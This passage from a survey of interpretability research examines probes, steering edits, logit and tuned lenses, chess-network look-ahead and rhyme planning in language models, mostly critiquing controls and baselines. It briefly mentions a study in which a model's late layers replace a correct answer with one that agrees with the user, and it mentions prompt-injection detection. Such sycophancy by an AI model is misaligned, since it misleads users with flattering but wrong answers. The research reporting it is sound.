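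Choosing the best move is also easier than predicting all the distances. The obstacles that matter most are often next to the agent, and the prompt states separately whether each neighbouring cell is free. A rule that heads for the goal and avoids blocked cells could often choose the best move on a 5×5 map. The obvious baseline is an equally simple probe trained on a simple encoding of the known map, the agent's position and the goal. Without it, or a control with random distances assigned to maps and positions, we can't tell how much the language model's computation contributed to the 97.9% result.

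In WebShop, the probe's main competitor is TF-IDF, a baseline that ranks products by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. Luo and colleagues call it strong because products that match the request tend to bring higher rewards. The probe still reached about 80% accuracy on pairs of products. Its target here, unlike the map distance, depends on the model's own later behaviour, so this result is the better evidence for value information in the sense of expected reward.

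These results show that the value information was absent from the chosen action, which is the weakest kind of absence. They don't imply that it was missing from the last layer. A model could produce the same table even if its last hidden state held the right ranking, or if the ranking could be recovered from its output probabilities with a fitted correction. For steering, Luo and colleagues used probes at layers between 58% and 81% of network depth, and they report that the Grid probe became accurate well before the final output. They also found that predictions of the full distance map improved in both intermediate and later layers.

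### Why the probe's direction was a poor lever

If the model represents the values but neglects them, strengthening them might improve its choices. Luo and colleagues first tried steering along the direction that the probe had found. Let $a^+$ be the action that the probe prefers and $a^-$ the alternative. They added an edit to the hidden state with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 16 and measured the model's preference between the two actions:

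$$m(\alpha) = \log \pi_\alpha(a^+ \mid s) - \log \pi_\alpha(a^- \mid s)$$

If the edit works, $m$ should rise steadily with $\alpha$. An edit just large enough to change the probe's reading by the intended amount had little effect at any layer. A larger edit in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

A probe can recover a value exactly even when editing the hidden state along the probe's direction has no effect on the model's behaviour. Let the hidden state consist of two numbers, $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is unrelated variation. The best probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $v$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to $h_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $h_2$. If the later layers use only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, this edit doesn't affect them. A real increase of 1 in $v$ would instead raise both $h_1$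 and the sum by 1 and leave $h_2$ unchanged.

Natural Value Transport (NVT), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, estimates this second kind of change. A probe predicts values from hidden states, while NVT predicts changes in hidden states from changes in values. For each training pair $i$, let $\Delta v_i$ be the difference in value and $\Delta h_{\ell,i}$ the difference between the hidden states at layer $\ell$. NVT fits a matrix $B_\ell$ by

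$$B_\ell = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \left\lVert \Delta h_{\ell,i} - B\,\Delta v_i \right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_F^2$$

The weights $w_i$ balance the training pairs, and the last term keeps the entries of $B$ small. To change the values by $\delta v$, the researcher adds $\alpha B_\ell\,\delta v$ to the hidden state. In the toy example, with enough data and a small $\lambda$, the fit gives $B = (1, 0)$, the direction in which the state moves.

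In WebShop, each pair is two products on the same page, and the edit pushes their hidden states apart by equal and opposite amounts. In Grid, each pair is two prompts that differ only in whether a certain cell is marked as an obstacle or as free. The value differences in Grid come from the distances that the probe decodes from the two prompts, so NVT still depends on the probe.

NVT shifted preferences more consistently than the probe's direction, mostly at later layers. Luo and colleagues compared it with same-size edits in random directions and with a shuffled version of NVT. In Grid, they made the shuffled version by refitting $B$ after pairing each change in hidden state with the values from another pair. Neither control consistently reproduced the late-layer effect, so the size of the edit doesn't explain it.

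The shuffled control is weaker in WebShop, where Luo and colleagues fitted $B$ on the correct pairs and then shuffled its entries. The result is close to another random direction, so it doesn't test whether a typical difference between two products, fitted without regard to which was worth more, would have worked just as well.

NVT's design also leaves it unclear what the edit changes. In Grid, the training prompts differ by an obstacle, so the learned edit may act much like telling the model that a cell is blocked. The model would then choose another move because its map had changed, whether or not it represents values. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may alter more than value. In WebShop, the products with higher values will often be the ones that match the request, so the edit may strengthen the model's representation of that match.

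### Results over whole episodes

Luo and colleagues then combined the two methods. At each decision, they used NVT to push the model towards the action the probe rated highest.

| Environment and model | Episodes | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% success | 30% success | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% success | 64% success | 16.9% |
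| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% success | 68% success | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 55.1% |

Every result improved. With 100 maps, the two larger models' gains in Grid are only six and nine episodes, which could be due to chance. The 7B model's gain of 16 is harder to attribute to chance.

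That gain might still have little to do with values. The 7B agent had looped in 85% of these episodes without steering, and almost any disturbance can free an agent that is stuck between two cells. Running the random and shuffled edits over whole episodes would have tested this, but Luo and colleagues didn't do that. Also, when steering produced a move into a known obstacle or off the map, they replaced it with the probe's highest-scoring legal move, so some moves came directly from the probe.

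The result for the 32B model in WebShop is stronger. Without steering, the agent's choices between products were about as good as a coin toss, so changing half of them at random shouldn't help on average. The rise from 0.358 to 0.452 with steering suggests that the probe's preferences were useful and that the edits made the model's choices follow them. It doesn't show that the preferences had to come from hidden states. Steering towards the product with the best word match would be a good comparison.

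The 454 episodes are also an unusual subset, since Luo and colleagues included only those in which the agent had to choose between several products. The agent looped in 2.0% of them, compared with 29.4% of its episodes overall. If no other episode among the 1,502 tasks involved such a choice, the gain over all tasks would be

$$0.094 \times \frac{454}{1502} \approx 0.028$$

Steering helps the 32B agent pick products but does nothing in the many episodes where it never gets that far.

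### What the labels give the probe

A more general objection to every comparison of this kind is that the probe was trained on correct answers and the model's output was not. In Grid, the probe was trained on the shortest distances for 1,200 maps, while the agent had only a prompt telling it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. If the agent had also been trained on those maps, it might have chosen as well as the probe.

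A linear probe learns from its training labels which features of the hidden state matter and how to weigh them, but its information about a new map has to come from the hidden state. A correct answer from the probe therefore shows that a learned linear function can compute the answer from the hidden state, but not that the model had already computed it. The phrase "represented but not used" could mean either.

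A researcher can make the comparison fairer by also training a readout on the model's output. This readout would be as simple as the probe and learn from the same labels, but it would receive only the model's log probabilities for the four moves. If it too found the best move, the ranking would be present in the probabilities and absent only from the choice. The researcher could also retrain the output map on the last hidden state. If that fixed the agent's choices, the fault would lie in the output map.

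### Hidden knowledge of facts

*Inside-Out* offers a more careful treatment of this objection. It is about factual questions, so it bears on plans and values only through its method. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers and $\tilde A$ the set of all plausible ones. A scoring function $S$ gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge relative to that function is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

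$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|\tilde A \setminus A|} \sum_{a \in A}\ \sum_{\tilde a \in \tilde A \setminus A} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a higher average $K$ than every function of the token probabilities, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The six candidate answers include two right ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate them orders three pairs correctly, because "BMW" is far more probable than "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" comes last. A second score is the probability that the model agrees when it is shown an answer and asked whether it is correct. This score orders five pairs correctly, and a linear probe orders all eight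 correctly. The relative gap between the probe and the second score is (8 − 5)/5, or 60%. But both correct answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do, so a program that looked for words from the question would also have ordered all eight correctly.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The relative gap averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In every case, the best of the three output scores came from asking the model to judge the answer. For Llama in particular, the gap would have been considerably larger without that score. The measured amount of hidden knowledge thus depends heavily on how hard a researcher tries to elicit it through the output.

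To limit the advantage of supervision, the researchers removed facts shared between the training and test questions. They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. This pushes the probe to compare answers to the same question rather than detect which questions the model finds easy. They found that 1,000 training questions worked about as well as 2,000, so the probe gained little from the additional labels.

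These precautions work better for facts than they would for grids. A probe can't learn whom a new person married from two thousand answers about other people's marriages, so it must get that from the language model. But it can learn a general rule for moving towards a goal from the labels of 1,200 small maps. Even so, *Inside-Out* doesn't include a scorer trained on the output side, most obviously one that learns from the same questions how best to combine the three output scores.

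The timing also differs, because the probe in *Inside-Out* reads a hidden state after the model has received both the question and a candidate answer. A high score shows that the model's states help to recognise the right answer, not that the answer was present when the model was about to produce a wrong one. This may explain why, in 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

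Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 samples gave an accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for taking the most probable token at each step and 22.3% for picking the sample with the highest overall probability. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model had not produced it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The probe could therefore recognise many correct answers that the model did not generate among its samples.

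### When another answer format recovers the information

A wrong answer may also reflect how the researcher asked for it. Two studies illustrate this with causal direction and grammar. Like the work on facts, they are relevant here because of their controls.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across the models, the yes-or-no answers were right in 35% to 52.5% of 80 cases, while a linear probe on the hidden state was right at least 96.9% of the time. Ding and Zhang had trained the probe only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, so it could not have learned from its labels to prefer the surprising answer.

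A control probe trained on random labels scored about 30 points lower than the real one, which is evidence against memorisation. The logit lens, another control, was right in only 50% to 58.3% of cases, so the information was not in a form that the model's output map could turn into "yes" or "no".

The most useful control changed only the question's format. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two labelled options, one for each causal direction, it was right in 98.8% of cases. In the same comparison, it was right in 26.3% of cases when asked a plain yes-or-no question. The model could express the right direction when the options spelled it out. The gap persisted when Ding and Zhang replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" or with Chinese equivalents, so it was not specific to those two words. They also acknowledge that the correct label partly coincides with the form of the question.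 Probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 67.2% on others, so some of the probe's success may depend on wording.

As in Grid, pushing the hidden state along a single direction had no detectable effect on the answers. Copying the whole hidden state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57.1% of the 42 answers that the 7B model had got wrong. This is weak evidence about the causal direction specifically, because the state was copied at layer 27 of 28, where it already contains much of the answer to the question it came from.

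*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary leaves in the first and John in the second, so a model that always picks the nearest noun fails on "promised". The paper measured the model's answers, the logit lens and a linear probe on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. When Qwen3-14B had to choose the better paraphrase, it was right in 58.3% of the "promised" cases, while the probe's best score was 100%.

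Here too, the answer format matters more than that comparison suggests. When Lu and colleagues presented the two options in both orders and averaged the scores, the 14B model got 93.8% of the "promised" cases right. They conclude that the order of the options doesn't explain the gap. That seems right for the smallest instruction-tuned model, which scored 50% on these cases even after averaging, but averaging removes most of the gap for the 14B model.

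The control for the probe is more convincing. It tests the probe on a particular verb after removing all sentences with that verb from the training data. For the 14B model, accuracy on "promised" sentences fell only from 95.8% to 94.4% with the standard choice of input. The probes for the six smaller models did much worse on unfamiliar verbs. Those probes had largely learned which verb goes with which answer, so their high scores on familiar verbs are poor evidence that the models encode who is to leave.

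Lu and colleagues also found that probe accuracy stayed high through the final layers, so the last layers had not lost the grammatical information found in the middle ones. In two instruction-tuned models, copying hidden states between sentences had its largest effect about ten layers after the one where the probe worked best. The researchers also tried adding the probe's direction to the smaller model's states, which corrected none of the 18 wrong answers they tested. Like the experiments with NVT, these results suggest that the best layer and direction for reading information can be the wrong ones for changing what the model does.

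## Reading a prediction out of every layer

The logit lens reads a prediction out of a middle layer without the labels that a probe needs. Researchers have used it to find cases where a middle layer favours the right answer but the output favours a wrong one, first in language models and later in a chess network. But a deep network gives a prediction at each of its many layers, and one of them will sometimes be right by luck.

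### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. At layer $\ell$ and position $t$ it computes

$$p_{\ell,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

This is the formula for the model's output, with an earlier hidden state in place of the last one. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the result is what the model would output if every later layer added nothing.

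Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that earlier layers often don't use the format that the output map expects. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and it was also unreliable on another model, BLOOM. Their tuned lens first translates the state with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that they train separately for each layer:

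$$q_{\ell,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training brings $q_{\ell,t}$ as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the model's final output. The features that most influenced its predictions also influenced the model itself.

This training target is a drawback for finding lost answers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) point out in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a lens trained to reproduce the final output learns to avoid predictions that differ from it. Suppose layer 16 holds the right answer, along with a sign that the model will end up copying a wrong one. A lens that imitates the output well would then give the wrong answer. The logit lens has no such bias, but its predictions can sometimes differ from the output merely because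 of the change of format.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt reported the best-known disagreement between layers in language models in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. They labelled every example correctly in some prompts and swapped the labels consistently in others, for instance by labelling every sports story as business. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, including sentiment, news topics and hate speech.

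With correct labels, the logit lens became more accurate from layer to layer. With false labels, its accuracy was similar at first, then diverged at a "critical layer" and fell. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. The table gives average accuracy with and without the layers after a cut-off, which was layer 16 in GPT-J.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
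|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so in this comparison only GPT-J's gain clearly exceeds the noise. In Llama-2-7B, however, the readout after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to attention. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J gave 47.6%, nearly the same as switching off the late layers entirely, while switching off only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. Some of these heads attend to earlier examples similar to the new item and copy their labels. Removing five such heads reduced the gap between true and false prompts by 38.9% on average.

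In GPT-J, false labels reduce accuracy by 28.1 points in the full model and 16.3 in the shortened one, so more than half of the drop is already present by layer 16. It's also debatable whether the full model's output is wrong, because the prompt relabels the classes consistently and a model that follows it has learned the task as given. The middle layers are more accurate only by the dataset's own labels. They encode a classification of text the model has already read, not a plan or an estimate of reward.

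Later work has built on the result more than disputed it. Belrose and colleagues extended it with the tuned lens and used related ideas to detect prompt injection, text that inserts unauthorized instructions into a prompt. Sandmann and colleagues group it with a later study of sycophancy, in which late layers replace a correct answer with one that agrees with the user.

### Training through a layer's prediction

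Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, treat each layer's readout as a policy in its own right:

$$\pi^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_\ell)$$

Tan and colleagues called these per-layer predictions "internal policies" and measured the entropy of each. Early layers had high entropy and the top layers almost none. The entropy fell gradually in Alibaba's Qwen models but abruptly, within the last three layers, in Llama models. The researchers described this fall as a move from exploration to convergence.

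Entropy may be high in an early layer because the output map does not fit that layer, rather than because the model is exploring. The formula also leaves out the rescaling step, so the probabilities get sharper as hidden states grow in norm, which they usually do with depth.

Their training method, BuPO, starts with a short phase that targets one layer. The full model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the update makes the tokens of the better answers more probable under $\pi^\ell$ instead of under the final output. After about 30 such steps, training switches to ordinary GRPO. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

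| Model | GRPO | Best other standard method | BuPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08 | 55.22 | 58.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23 | 63.36 | 66.36 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B | 18.58 | 17.84 | 19.59 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-8B | 24.11 | 26.43 | 27.79 |

BuPO came first in every row of the table, but the method is fragile. Running the first phase for 50 steps instead of 30 cut Qwen3-4B's average to 42.11, and 70 steps cut it to 9.89. The choice of layer barely mattered for that model; layers 6, 26 and 35 all scored between 57.98 and 58.51. But for Qwen3-8B, layer 6 gave the gain in the table, while layers 21 and 35 did worse than plain GRPO. In the Llama models, only a layer near the end worked. Tan and colleagues choose the last layer whose MLP still raises entropy, and in all four models this rule picked the best of the three layers they tried.

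Multiplying any layer's state by $U$ yields a probability distribution, so obtaining one does not by itself show that a model "secretly contains" internal policies, as the subtitle puts it. Neither entropy nor benchmark scores show whether layer 6 had better answers than the output. During the first phase, the states at layer 6 became more similar to those of the final layers, so the training seems to have added something to layer 6 rather than released something already there.

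### A chess network with known answers

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a transformer that takes a chess position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Although it isn't a language model, it is useful here because chess puzzles have known solutions, so a researcher can check each layer's predicted move against the right one. Leela has one hidden state for each of the 64 squares, and its output map uses all 64. By contrast, the logit lens in a language model reads a single token position and misses whatever the layer holds at the others.

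The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. A second output, the value head, estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, a search program uses both outputs to explore thousands of continuations. The studies here mostly examine the network without the search program, so it chooses its move in a single pass.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network considers later moves during that pass. They chose puzzles that a weaker network finds hard and Leela solves. Call the player's first move move 1, the opponent's reply move 2 and the player's next move move 3. They had three kinds of evidence:

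- They altered the board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, and copied the resulting hidden states into the original run one square at a time. The destination square of move 3 had an unusually large effect on the choice of move 1, although no piece had moved there yet.
- They found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Cutting a single connection in one head, from the destination of move 3 to that of move 1, could sharply lower the probability of the right move.
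- A probe predicted move 3 with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

The first two tests change the network's internal states, so they are evidence that Leela uses information about a later move to choose the present one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that this behaviour varies greatly with the position. In some positions the look-ahead reached seven moves, and the network appeared to process several possible lines.

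### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets right, while Sandmann and colleagues studied its failures. Leela rescales its states after each layer in a way that breaks the usual logit lens, so Sandmann's team switched off everything the later layers add but kept the rescaling. The method has no trained parts.

From about 900,000 puzzles, they selected those in which some earlier layer ranked the correct first move highest but the output did not. They kept the difficulty filters and also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

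In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player gives up material, and most begin with a check or capture. The network preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step in 63.4% of the puzzles, so in most of them it was the final MLP that displaced it.

The change is often smaller than the word "forgotten" suggests. The median probability of the right move fell from 26.2% at the second-last layer to 15.9% at the output. The network therefore still gives the right move some probability, even though it chooses another.

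The value head rated the right move above the network's own choice in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues played each move on a separate board, ran the network again on both and compared the values. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gave average probabilities of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the win probability rose to 75.6%.

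The low first estimate is what a state value should be. $V^\pi$ averages over the moves that the policy would make, and the policy gave the right move only 16.9% on average. That move contributes about

$$0.169 \times 0.757 \approx 0.128$$

or 12.8 points of the 23.0% chance of winning that results from averaging over all the moves. The two outputs agree, and both miss the solution. The 97.0% means that Leela can recognise a good position once it is on the board, as the search program relies on it to do. It is not evidence that the hidden states at the puzzle position held the higher value.

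### Fifteen guesses at one move

To count as forgotten, a puzzle needs only one layer to have the right move on top. This is a more extreme form of the bias that comes from reporting the best layer, because the best layer can differ from puzzle to puzzle. Counting the encoded board before the first layer, Leela gives 15 readouts before the output. If each were an independent guesser with a 5% chance of being right, the share of puzzles that at least one of them solved would be

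$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

If fifteen players each solved 5% of puzzles independently, more than half of all puzzles would be solved by at least one player. Layers are far from independent, because each starts from the result of the one before. If they always agreed, the share would be only 5%. The calculation therefore illustrates the risk but does not estimate its size.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the risk is real. In a position with 38 legal moves, the 15 readouts before the output ranked eight different moves first. The network solved this puzzle, but if any of the seven wrong moves had been the solution, the network would have appeared to find the solution in a middle layer and then drop it. Early layers also tend to favour captures, and most solutions are captures, so their top-ranked moves should be correct more often than moves chosen at random from all the legal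 ones.

Some of the paper's checks answer this objection, and the best of them fix the layer in advance. At the second-last layer alone, the right move ranked first in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, or 43.7%. If the set had come from layers guessing independently, each with a 5% chance of being right, any one layer would be right in about 9% of it (0.05 divided by 0.54). After the last attention step, the right move ranked first in 63.4%. Luck spread over many layers can't account for either figure.

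In a second check, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether those late answers depend on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer, then cut the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified.

| Connections cut | Right move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| From move 3's square to move 1's square | 29.9% |
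| All 4,095 others in the same head | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in the same head | 5.8% |

Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the first figure to 44.4%, while cutting the strongest other connections in both heads gave 7.5%. A lucky guess would not be expected to depend on these particular connections.

This evidence covers only part of the set. Of the 3,781 puzzles where the second-last layer ranked the right move first, cutting both connections removed it in 32.2%, or about 1,220 puzzles. That is 14% of the 8,648. Sandmann and colleagues rightly call such rates lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. But the two heads are in layers 12 and 13, so they can't explain a right move that appears at layer 5 and is gone by layer 8. Luck could still explain puzzles of that kind.

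The other checks leave luck untouched:

- The value head's 97.0% compares boards on which the moves have already been played, whatever the earlier layers had on top.
- The requirement that the network find the later moves tests whether it can finish a line that someone else has started.
- A probe predicted move 3 in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, against 90% of the solved ones, but it received the true destination of move 1, which the network had not chosen.
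- Four other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles. Each of them had many layers in which to be right once.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether training had taught the network to reject these moves. They ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on every forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. The network's output was therefore wrong by the standard it was trained on.

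The analysis lacks a count of wrong moves that earlier layers ranked first and later layers dropped. For each forgotten puzzle, one could pick another capture or check at random and see how often some earlier layer had ranked it first. If wrong moves were ranked first and then dropped about as often as the solutions are, the total of 8,648 would mean little, though the results for the late layers would stand.

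### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used scores from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, such as one for threats from the opponent. For a score $c$, a position $s$ and the position $s_m$ after move $m$, the preference of a policy $\pi$ is the average change that its moves would bring:

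$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Late layers put more weight on removing the opponent's threats and protecting the king, and less on attack. The researchers then used 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games to find the direction in the hidden states that would most increase the preference for removing threats. When they pushed the states at layer 13 the opposite way, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

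They chose the strength of the push on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, so the 71.7% does not come from tuning on the test cases. On that set, the push raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, while 50 random directions had far less effect. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures.

This result is weaker evidence that the push restored solutions earlier layers had found. On the same 10,000 puzzles, the push solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Based on the overall figures, roughly 280 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones and 240 were puzzles no layer had solved. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles because their answers are bold. In the forgotten set, the first move was a capture, check or sacrifice 98.3% of the time. The push may solve forgotten puzzles more often because the network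 already ranked the right move closer to the top.

Sandmann and colleagues considered whether the push merely favours certain types of move. Scores that better distinguished such moves tended to work better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45, but the score for the opponent's threats worked better than this correlation predicts. Pushing directly towards checks and captures would be a useful comparison.

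*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from another Leela network that fits the same account. The network assigns a probability of only 28.8% to a move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a different move. By changing individual features inside the network, Lin and colleagues traced this preference to too much weight on defence around one pawn. They examined this one position in detail, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

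### Earlier layers are weaker players

Despite these results, Leela plays worse if it stops early. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by having the layers' policies play one another. The full network reached 2268 on the Elo scale of playing strength, the readout one layer before the end reached 1670, and the middle layers were around 1,000. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 598 points lower can expect about 3% of the points in a match.

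The puzzle results are similar. The second-last layer had the right move in 3,781 forgotten puzzles, where the output was wrong, but it was wrong in 23.3% of the puzzles that the full network solved, or about 5,500. On these two sets, the last layer corrects more moves than it spoils, though the exact balance is uncertain because the forgotten set went through an extra filter. The earlier layer would be useful to someone who knew in advance which puzzles the output would get wrong, but the network doesn't have that information when it plays.

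The earlier layers may predict poorly partly because they don't match the output map, as was the case in TabPFN-3. Training a separate readout on the solutions for each layer would show how much the mismatch contributes.

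## Patching and steering a planned rhyme

Probes can find information about later text without showing that the model uses it. Rhyming couplets make it easier to test whether it does. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so the model has few good choices for that word even before it starts the line. A researcher therefore knows what to look for in the hidden states at the line break. They can replace those states with states from a poem that needs a different rhyme, then use a pronouncing dictionary to check which rhyme the model produces.

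A model can rhyme well without planning, because it can attend to the first line at any point. If the first line ends in "grab it", the model could write "His hunger was like a starving" with no ending prepared, then attend back to "grab it" and choose a word that fits both the sound and the sense. Researchers call this improvisation. A model that plans would have the rhyme, or even the word "rabbit", ready at the line break and would choose the second line's other words to lead up to it.

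### Rabbit and habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They examined the model through a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a simpler kind, with a separate transcoder for each layer, which shows the principle:

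$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input, $\hat m$ approximates its output and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The list $z$ is far longer than $h$, but training keeps almost all its entries at zero on any given text. Researchers call the entries features, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a vowel sound. To suppress or strengthen a feature, which is a form of steering, a researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and adds $W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output.

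Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed to suit it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

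In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Haiku wrote a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit", although "rabbit" doesn't rhyme with "light".

The suppression result is the better evidence that Haiku stores a particular word. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a state that held only the sound would not favor either word. The added features show that Haiku can write towards a word a researcher has inserted, but not that it usually stores one on its own. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

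The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or Haiku doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the researchers gave no figure for steering strength and that nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment, because the model and its transcoder are private.

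### Decoding the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using only linear probes and patching. For the probes, they had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each test model write new ones. They trained the probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the word that ended the test model's line, and tested them on the other 200.

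As a control, they also trained the same kind of probe on the models' continuations of 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of general writing. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they could not distinguish it from that of a baseline that used only word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, yet the probe at the line break did far better than the eight-token probe on general text. It also did better than probes inside the second line, which are closer to the rhyme.

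To compare models of different sizes, Ma and Rui measured the gap between accuracy at the line break and accuracy at the first token of the second line, using the layer where that gap was largest. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8B parameters, the confidence intervals for the gap included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap. Choosing the layer with the largest gap inflates all these numbers. With 200 test couplets, that inflation could account for much of the 0.11 but not for the 0.38.

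The general-text control shows that distant words aren't decodable everywhere in these models, but it doesn't distinguish a plan from a memory of the first line. If the state at the line break encodes that the first line ended in "fright", a probe can learn from its training couplets that "night" often follows. *Before the Choice* warns more generally that a decoder may learn to reconstruct a property that the model never computed.

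Ma and Rui acknowledge a related possibility, that the line break only collects information from the word before it and nothing later uses that information. It would help to probe the same first lines in prompts that ask for a prose continuation. If the sound were just as decodable there, the line break would hold it whether or not the model needed a rhyme.

### Swapping one rhyme for another

Patching tests whether anything later reads the state. One of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs shows how it works:

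1. The clean prompt asks for a couplet and gives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Left alone, the model should end the next line with a word like "night".
2. The corrupted prompt is identical except that "fear" replaces "fright". The researchers run the model on it and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, for example at the line break.
3. They run the clean prompt again, but at that layer and position they put in the saved state. Everything else in the prompt still comes from the "fright" version.
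4. The model writes the rest of the couplet, and a program checks whether the last word rhymes with "fear".

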